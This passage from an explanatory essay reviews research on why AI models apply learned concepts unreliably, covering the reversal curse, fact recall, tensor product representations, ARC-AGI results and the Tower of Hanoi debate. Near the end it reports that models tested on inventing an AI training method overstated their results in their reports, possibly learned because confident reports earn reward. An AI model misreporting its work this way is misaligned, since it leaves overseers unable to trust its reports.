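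The result reversed when the network could see only the last two positions. The force then became readable almost perfectly (0.999), and the ellipse less so (about 0.9). Newton's mechanics explains why two positions are enough. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at the current position. Two points show very little of a curve, so the easiest way to predict the third is to work out a.

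This complicates the choice between a general rule and many local shortcuts. Kepler's ellipses are a true general rule, but they don't help with questions about force. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks with the longer view made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's rule. Prediction may require a model of the process behind the data, but that model will be whichever one predicts best, and people may want a different one. Liu and colleagues could read the force from a network, but that doesn't show that the network uses it.

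It's unclear how much this applies to language models. The orbit networks were trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training text includes Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. These models can presumably state Newton's law, so this could be another case of a model failing to apply a rule it can state. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, there were only five solar systems, and writing out hundreds of tiny decimals is awkward for a language model. A fairer test would tell the model what the numbers are and let it run code.

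### A solver that fails on solved puzzles

A much smaller experiment shows how a network can learn a skill thoroughly without learning its simplest case. The 15-puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four board, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) wrote each game as a sentence. The first 16 tokens represent the starting board, each later token represents the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. He used an ordinary program to solve a million random boards, then trained a small GPT only on the resulting sentences.

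By most standards, the network had learned to solve the puzzle. It solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of the 3,000 test boards it made exactly the moves that the program would have made. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because it had seen only a million of the puzzle's more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from finished. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%.

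He attributes this to how rare easy boards are. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards probably contained none. The network learned from well-scrambled boards, and nothing in its training required it to handle easier ones.

But every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from finished, so the network must have predicted the last move correctly thousands of times. The training data never included such a board at the start of a sentence. A person would treat the board as the same whether it had just been set up or reached after 80 moves. The network apparently hadn't connected the two, so it could apply what it had learned about the last move only at the end of a long game.

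Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix this failure. Language models see easy cases of most things, so they don't necessarily share it. But they may have similar failures with things people rarely write down. Mineault and colleagues suggest that noticing one's own mistakes is one example.

### "A is B" and "B is A"

Something similar happens with facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They wrote each fact in 30 different ways but always kept the name and description in the same order. The table shows the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy afterwards, in percent.

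| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

In the reverse order, the model didn't even give the right name a higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Adding other facts in both orders, to suggest that facts can be reversed, didn't help either.

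The training loss explains how this can happen. Reading "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" adjusts the weights to raise

P(description | name).

When a training sentence gives a name before its description, the loss includes a term for P(description | name) but none for P(name | description), which a reverse question requires. By Bayes' rule, P(name | description) is proportional to P(description | name) × P(name), so a system with consistent probabilities would raise both conditional probabilities. But next-word training doesn't force a network to be consistent in this way, and GPT-3 wasn't.

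When the statement is in the prompt, however, a model such as GPT-4 easily infers the reverse. So the models can apply the rule that if A is B, then B is A to text in the prompt, but training doesn't apply it to the facts it stores in the weights. Someone who looked only at the reverse questions might wrongly conclude that GPT-3 had no grasp of identity at all.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. When asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named and asked for their famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts, because GPT-4's training data is unknown and the researchers selected pairs for which it had named the parent correctly. They didn't test people, who may have a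 milder version of the same problem.

The reversal curse is one of the clearest cases in which the training method causes the problem, and changing the method reduces it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. These models did far better on reverse questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in gaps. On one test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Both had learned from text, so the direction of prediction seems to matter more here than the lack of contact with the world.

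### Facts that are stored but don't come out

A wrong answer to a reverse question could mean that the fact isn't in the model, or that it is there but the model can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research study (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), tried to separate these cases for 13 models. The researchers wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Every model answered every question eight times, with and without written reasoning, which the researchers call thinking.

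The paper counts a fact as stored if a model can complete it in its original context, for example by continuing a Wikipedia article cut off just before the answer. Each fact has two such questions, and getting more than half of the gradable answers right on either is enough. The paper counts a fact as known only if the model passes all four questions asked without that context, two in the original direction and two reversed.

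By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with thinking.

Some of this gap comes from how storage and recall are defined. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would pass at least one of the two storage questions 99% of the time, but all four of the others only 66% of the time. That would look like a large failure of recall even though every question was equally hard. Chances of passing questions about the same fact are surely not independent, so the definitions must have a smaller effect than this, but the headline figures probably still overstate the problem.

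The comparisons between kinds of facts are more convincing because both kinds are held to the same standard. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones, by about 9 points for GPT-5. That gap is much smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found, probably because many facts on Wikipedia appear elsewhere in the opposite order.

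Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones when the models could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the link in both directions and fail only at recalling it. That is plausible, though a model can sometimes pick the right option by ruling out the others.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. With thinking, models trained to reason recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts that hadn't counted as stored. Thinking also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions to 2 points.

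Reasoning helps models recall facts even when a question needs no reasoning, and *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) found two causes. Some of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the words are. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model still recalled substantially more than without any reasoning. The other cause is that models write down related facts, which make the answer easier to find. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, a model may first list the previous nine. A model given only such a list got most of the benefit. But when a model invented one of the related facts, it was much less likely to reach the right answer.

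In a blog post about the recall study, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that further gains in factual accuracy may come less from larger models than from better use of what models have stored. This fits their results for Google's Gemma 3 family, where the share of facts that weren't stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, but the share that was stored and couldn't be recalled grew.

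These studies are about facts, and a concept is more than a fact. Still, GPT-4o's failure with the ABAB poem also looks like trouble using what it had learned. If the problem was retrieval, a reasoning model should do better on such poems because it can write out the rhyme scheme first.

### How a network could store a list

To apply a concept, a network also has to keep track of how things are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, but only the first describes energetic cats. To tell them apart, the network has to represent which animal does the chasing somewhere in its internal numbers.

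One proposal, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s, is the tensor product representation. Take the list Q, M, Z, and suppose that each letter has a code of two numbers: Q = (1, 2), M = (3, 1) and Z = (2, 5). Adding the codes gives (6, 8), but it does so for Z, M, Q as well, so the order is lost. Smolensky's solution is to combine each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role. The roles also have codes:

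- first = (1, 0, 0)
- second = (0, 1, 0)
- third = (0, 0, 1)

The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in one code by every number in the other. For M in second place, it gives a table with the rows 0, 3, 0 and 0, 1, 0. Adding the tables for all three letters gives the rows 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 5. For Z, M, Q, the rows are 2, 3, 1 and 5, 1, 2, so the two lists now have different tables.

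With these simple roles, each letter has its own column. In a real network, the codes are much longer and the numbers are mixed together, so no single number belongs to one letter. The general equation is

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃) + b,

where f is a filler, r is a role, and W and b do the mixing. However thorough the mixing, one can still change the last letter by subtracting "Z in third place" and adding "U in third place":

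E(Q, M, Z) − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third) = E(Q, M, U).

### Replacing a network's representations with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks develop this structure by themselves. They fit the equation to a network's internal numbers, then replaced those numbers with the equation's output and let the network continue. If it still answers correctly, the equation has captured what the network needs to answer.

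This worked well for small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of letters, but only with suitable roles. For one kind of network that reversed lists, roles based on each letter's position from the left matched poorly, while roles based on its position from the right, or from both ends, matched well. The equation failed on all three tasks when every letter had the same role, which discards the order.

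The main test gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting, such as turning sentences into questions. When the researchers replaced the model's representations of the input in every layer, its accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

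They could also edit the model's internal representation of the input. When GPT-OSS was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the representation of "3" in its role and added that of "8" in the same role, and the answer changed from −14 to −34. With "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed the role of "polite", and the model continued as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended new answer an average of 90.3% of the time. This is better evidence than a readout like the one Liu and colleagues used, because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on the structure.

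A network could also pass these tests by storing a separate code for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". To check, McCoy and colleagues fit the equation with some pairs left out. They might include no list with C in third place. The equation usually still predicted how the network represented such lists, so the network must combine letters and positions in a regular way. The main exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one of the small networks.

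GPT-OSS had a lot of training beyond next-word prediction, so its results alone don't show which stage of training produced the structure. But the researchers tested GPT-2 XL and Pythia-12b as well, which were trained only to predict text. The equation could stand in for these models' representation of the full stop after a list or sentence, and another network could recover the words in order from it. This is evidence against the claim that next-word prediction teaches only which words go together, and it fits Mondorf and colleagues' finding that a model grouped ConceptARC puzzles by the action they required.

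However, the equation describes how the model stores a question, not how it works out the answer. The researchers also had to specify the roles themselves, and all the questions followed templates. Identifying the subject of a sentence is also much simpler than recognising a sunk cost.

### Structure that works imperfectly

The same study shows how a model can have the right structure and still make mistakes. A second network tried to recover complex sentences from GPT-OSS's representation of the full stop, and it got 71% exactly right. It got 96% right when it was given the representation calculated from the equation instead, even though it had learned from GPT-OSS's. McCoy and colleagues think GPT-OSS follows the equation only approximately, and that the equation's representation works better because it lacks the noise in GPT-OSS's.

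This puts them between two older positions in cognitive science. One is that neural networks make symbols unnecessary, and the other is that networks can succeed only by implementing symbols exactly. On their account, networks closely approximate a system of symbols. That account also weakens the case for adding explicit symbols from outside, as Marcus wants, though an explicit rule would still have the advantage of working every time.

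They also have to explain why networks often fail with new combinations. In earlier research, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. A network that combined fillers and roles freely shouldn't have this problem. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular codes only for the combinations in its training data. These codes would look systematic after training but wouldn't extend to new cases. They haven't tested this, but it would fit the 15-puzzle network, whose skill covered only the kinds of boards in its training data.

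*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be one piece of information in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. An adding machine with these faults might use separate methods for small and large numbers, and its answers might change with the names in a word problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that tests on ordinary data largely miss these faults.

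Their evidence comes from small networks that each produce a single picture. They compared networks from an open-ended evolutionary search with networks trained in the usual way to produce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks were much better organised inside. This shows that a correct output doesn't guarantee a well-organised network. It is weak evidence of how disorganised a language model is, because a network that draws only one picture gains almost nothing from reusable parts. A language model has to predict trillions of words with a limited number of weights, so using one method for many cases saves a lot of capacity.

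The edits to GPT-OSS test entanglement in a language model more directly. If its representations were badly entangled, moving "polite" to another noun should have disrupted the rest of the sentence, and it usually didn't. Some of the roughly 10% of edits that failed may have had such side effects. But all the edits were on tasks that GPT-OSS already did quite well, and entanglement may be worse on tasks where models are brittle.

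### Tracing a reworded problem through the network

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked inside models at the point where they fail. They gave three small open-weight models 677 pairs of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The problems in each pair differed only in the characters' names or in how numbers were written, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". A flip meant that a model solved the original but failed the reworded version.

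| Model | Flips, all pairs | Flips, names | Flips, number format | Failures that patching fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These rates are much higher than the drops in the Apple study, but the two aren't directly comparable because a flip counts only changes from right to wrong. If a model also went from wrong to right on other pairs, its overall accuracy would fall by less. Han and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

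The last column shows the results of activation patching. The researchers ran a model on both versions of a problem. At one layer, they replaced the reworded version's internal numbers for the words that differed with those from the original. If the model then got the right answer, the fault must have passed through that layer at those words. They tried every layer on 60 flipped problems per model.

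Patching a single layer fixed most of Llama's failures. This suggests that Llama could do the mathematics but failed because of how it represented a name or a price, much as damaged spelling seems to make models misread a question. Patching one layer did not work in Mistral and Qwen because the disturbance had spread too widely. Switching off parts of the network fixed more of their failures, and the parts that mattered most differed between the two models.

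Finding the fault didn't make it easy to repair. The best method fixed 12.2% of Llama's flipped problems, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Directly editing Qwen's weights made the model slightly worse. The three models, though similar in size and design, failed at similar tasks for different internal reasons, so a repair that works for one may not work for another.

None of the three models was trained to reason at length, and all have at most 8 billion weights. GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy when the Apple researchers changed names and numbers, so it may work quite differently inside. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because patching requires access to a model's weights, but researchers could repeat the experiment on GPT-OSS, whose weights are public. If rewording a problem disturbed the roles and fillers that McCoy and colleagues found there, that result would link a failure in the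 model's answers to a structure that researchers already know how to edit.

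## Has the gap narrowed as models improved?

To find out whether new models fail in the same way as old ones, researchers have to give both the same test, because looking inside a model can explain only that model's failures. The longest record of such testing comes from ARC, Chollet's grid puzzles, which now exist in three versions.

### Three versions of ARC

Chollet published the first version in 2019, and for years language models did badly on it, as did most programs built specifically for it. ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best score in its contest rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. The table shows some of the main results since then.

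| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | early o3 | 76% and 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, official setup | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, official setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, official setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
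| ARC-AGI-3, official setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Chollet and colleagues reported the 3% when they introduced ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize reported the 37.6%. Buntz (2026) gives the 0.5% in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in two posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

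The fall from 88% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence of extreme brittleness than it looks, even though both tests use the same kind of grids. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 was not the version that had scored 88%, and ARC Prize makes each new test harder as models improve, so low first scores are partly a result of the design. The speed of the recovery is harder to explain away. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from near 0% to near 100% in about 18 months, and the same rise took about six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup.

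When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of between two and ten who tried it (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), not that a typical person can solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles and 64% on its public evaluation puzzles. Since ARC-AGI-2 is harder, a model that scores 95.8% on it is probably much better at these puzzles than most people.

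However, a system no longer has to be a leading general-purpose model to do well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% in the 2026 contest and the best scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. The winning programs run offline. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill at these puzzles but weaker evidence of a general ability to learn concepts. The score also covers only one use of each rule, and PotARCin found that models that solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle often failed at another use of its rule.

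### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, see what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a score of 70% doesn't mean the model finished 70% of the games.

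ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels in the adapted setup. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. The result matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, because the model learned new rules from less experience of the game than a typical successful player did.

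The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The program that runs the test, called a harness, sends the model the state of the game and passes the model's chosen action back to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness uses features designed by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and to summarise the older parts of the conversation when it gets too long.

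A person playing under the standard conditions would forget the reasoning behind each move and have to rely on a notebook. Most people would play worse that way, and ARC Prize didn't test people under those conditions. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. In the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. It needed little extra reasoning to learn the rules when it could remember the game, so its main difficulty in the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had learned.

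OpenAI had raised this problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's games although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Sol's official score was 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to a sixth. ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup for every company so that scores are comparable.

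The adapted harness is the better test of whether a model can learn a game's rules, but the standard one also tests whether it can decide what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 79% shows that a model can do quite well at both. Scores in March were below 1%, though some of the improvement may reflect changes in how ARC Prize runs the standard test. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so high scores are little evidence that a model understands concepts such as irony or fairness.

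### The "Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models had run into a barrier. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

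On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers concluded that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

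*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. With room for three people in the boat, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team counted models as failing when they didn't find one. Lawsen also pointed out that a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so the largest puzzles didn't fit in the models' allowance of 64,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they were stopping early to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, several models usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

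The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a later version, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the models they tested had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before they ran out of space. Lawsen's programs are weak evidence too, because he ran few trials and textbook code for the Tower of Hanoi is widely available online. A model could reproduce that code without being able to follow it, much as GPT-4o could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but not use it.

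In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to rule out answer length as the cause of failure, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. It did far better on River Crossing once every puzzle was solvable, though a puzzle's size was a poor measure of its difficulty. The model reliably handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four, and also managed the puzzles with a boat for two, the size Apple had used with three pairs. It struggled most with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to cross.

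### Small errors in long solutions

Slips alone can ruin a Tower of Hanoi solution even when a model knows the rule, as in the earlier example with eight discs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. If a model has a 0.1% chance of making a slip on each move and never corrects one, its chance of a perfect solution is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

The models Apple tested did worse than this. With ten discs, they typically made their first mistake within about 100 moves. If half of all attempts fail by move 100, the error rate is about 0.7% per move, and fewer than one attempt in a thousand will reach the end. So a fairly small error rate would be enough to produce the collapse.

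But a constant rate doesn't fit everything Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but fewer than 50 with 12, although the rule is the same. Shojaee and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, removing the randomness from its answers. Its accuracy still collapsed, and at eight discs it did worse than with randomness, so unlucky token choices can't be the main cause.

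Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better account of the slips. As a network works through a long, repetitive task, it pays a little attention to the wrong tokens, and these small errors add up. It gives a wrong answer only when the total passes a threshold. For a task of length c, the simplest version of their formula gives

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²)),

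where r measures the noise in the network. (The full formula also lets the number of likely wrong answers vary.) With r = 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100% at 100 moves, 67% at 300 and 10% at 1,000. A constant slip rate that gave the same 67% at 300 moves would give 88% at 100 and 26% at 1,000. Accumulating errors therefore produce a long stretch of near-perfect answers followed by a steep fall, which is easy to mistake for a sudden loss of understanding.

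Raju and Netrapalli tested this on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the discs in random order to prevent models from using a memorised solution, and told them exactly how to work out each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves rose, roughly as the formula predicts. Because the models didn't have to find the solution themselves, Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated error caused the collapse. The fit doesn't prove this, since they chose the formula's two parameters separately for each model and task, and other formulas could predict a similar decline.

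A more troubling exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition of long numbers. Its accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer, and the formula couldn't describe it. The formula worked when the researchers made Gemini follow one fixed procedure, so they suspect it had been switching between methods. A person who understands column addition can use it for numbers of any length, so a model that changes method for no good reason has a less robust grasp of addition, even if each method is often right.

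The kind of mistake a model makes also matters. *LEAD* (2026) distinguished errors in choosing the next move from errors in updating the board afterwards. In Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini mostly made updating errors because it lost track of long rows of identical pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, it mostly chose the wrong move. Choosing the wrong move could still be a lapse in applying a known rule, but it is less obviously a clerical error than miscopying a row of pieces.

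If slips are the main problem, a small improvement per step should make a big difference. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that with an accuracy of p on every step, a model has an even chance of completing

ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. They tested this ability by giving models a table of words and numbers, then a list of words whose numbers they had to look up and add to a running total. The models didn't have to plan anything. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps in one go. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

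The models in this test also became less accurate as the task went on, partly because they copied the pattern of their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by planting errors in the earlier answers, which made later ones worse. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but reasoning models weren't. Their resistance, together with the longer runs, is fairly direct evidence that one source of brittleness shrank during 2025.

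Other researchers have worked around the remaining errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. This shows that a system can complete a long task even if its models are sometimes wrong, but not that a single model could do it.

### When writing out steps helps

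The Tower of Hanoi may be an unusually bad task for written reasoning. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) argue in *Boule or Baguette?* that it matters whether a set of problems is broad and shallow, with many different problems that each take few steps, or narrow and deep, with fewer kinds of problems that each take many steps.

Their test used over 23 million statements in formal logic, each true or false. They trained some copies of small open models to write out a proof before answering and other copies to answer immediately. The training proofs were all of median length or shorter, and the test used longer ones. The broadest set allowed statements of any form, and the deepest consisted of versions of the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A proof of this in this kind of logic can be extremely long, even though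 the principle sounds obvious.

Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the broad sets, but models that answered immediately did better on the deep and narrow ones, by up to 50 percentage points. The Kempner Institute's November summary, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), suggests that written steps help a model handle variety, but that a long series of steps dilutes the information it needs.

On deep problems, the models that wrote proofs often never finished, but when they did, they generally made fewer wrong classifications, so the 50-point difference doesn't mean that the proofs led them to the wrong conclusion. The models that answered immediately may also have used shortcuts, which are easier to find when the statements are all alike. Tong and colleagues scored only the final "true" or "false", so their main results can't rule this out. They trained their models to imitate finished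 proofs and didn't use reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to stop, check or choose a shorter route.

Still, their distinction helps explain why reasoning models can look both so good and so bad. The Tower of Hanoi is a baguette because it has one puzzle for each number of discs, and each added disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. Everyday concepts are mostly boules. For example, checking whether a poem follows an ABAB rhyme scheme takes a few steps, but there is no limit to the variety of poems. If the result applies to larger models, written reasoning should help most with the kind of concept that GPT-4o misapplied, and a model's collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is a poor guide to how it will handle such concepts.

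### New proofs and a missing training method

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. According to OpenAI's October 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, a computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify line by line.

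This proof rules out the strongest conclusion people drew from Apple's study, that models of this general kind can't keep a long argument consistent. Apple could still be right about the models it tested, which were more than a year older. Like other proofs of open conjectures, this one can't have come from memory, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the same model applies simple concepts.

A different test from the same month had a less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Among those that hadn't seen the paper on the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved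 2%. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method, even though they already knew about it.

In their reports, the models overstated what they had achieved. A researcher who understands what counts as evidence for an improvement shouldn't claim one that the experiments don't support. The models could presumably explain this principle, so their reports look like another failure to apply a concept they can state. They may also have learned in training that a confident report earns a better reward. Their failure to invent a successful method is less relevant. It isn't brittleness in itself, since most human researchers would probably also fail to match one particular published success, and the test used only one such method.

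In mathematics, a proof checker rejects overconfident claims, but research on training methods has no such check, and its results arrive more slowly and are noisier. The contrast between the two October results fits the critics' view that models improve most where a computer can verify the answer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the proof came from a different model and OpenAI could choose which successes to publish.

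Results on ordinary work fall in between. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. In an earlier test, models failed all the tasks that a colleague gave them from his own work.

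### Where the gains come from

Larger models, reinforcement learning, better tools and practice on similar problems have all contributed, and developers usually change several of these at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (pre-training is mostly next-word prediction) but doesn't separate their effects. A few experiments allow a comparison.

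Scale helps even when a model already has the rule. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, all but the smallest models were almost perfect at a single step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. Reasoning training seems to help more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same underlying network, but only R1 could complete a long series of steps in one go. Some of that advantage comes from being able to write more before answering, but the training teaches the model how to use the extra text.

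The effect of tools and memory is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, where changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from about 30% to 99.95%, although this is the developers' figure for their own product. Better harnesses can't explain all the progress, since scores in the standard setup also rose steeply.

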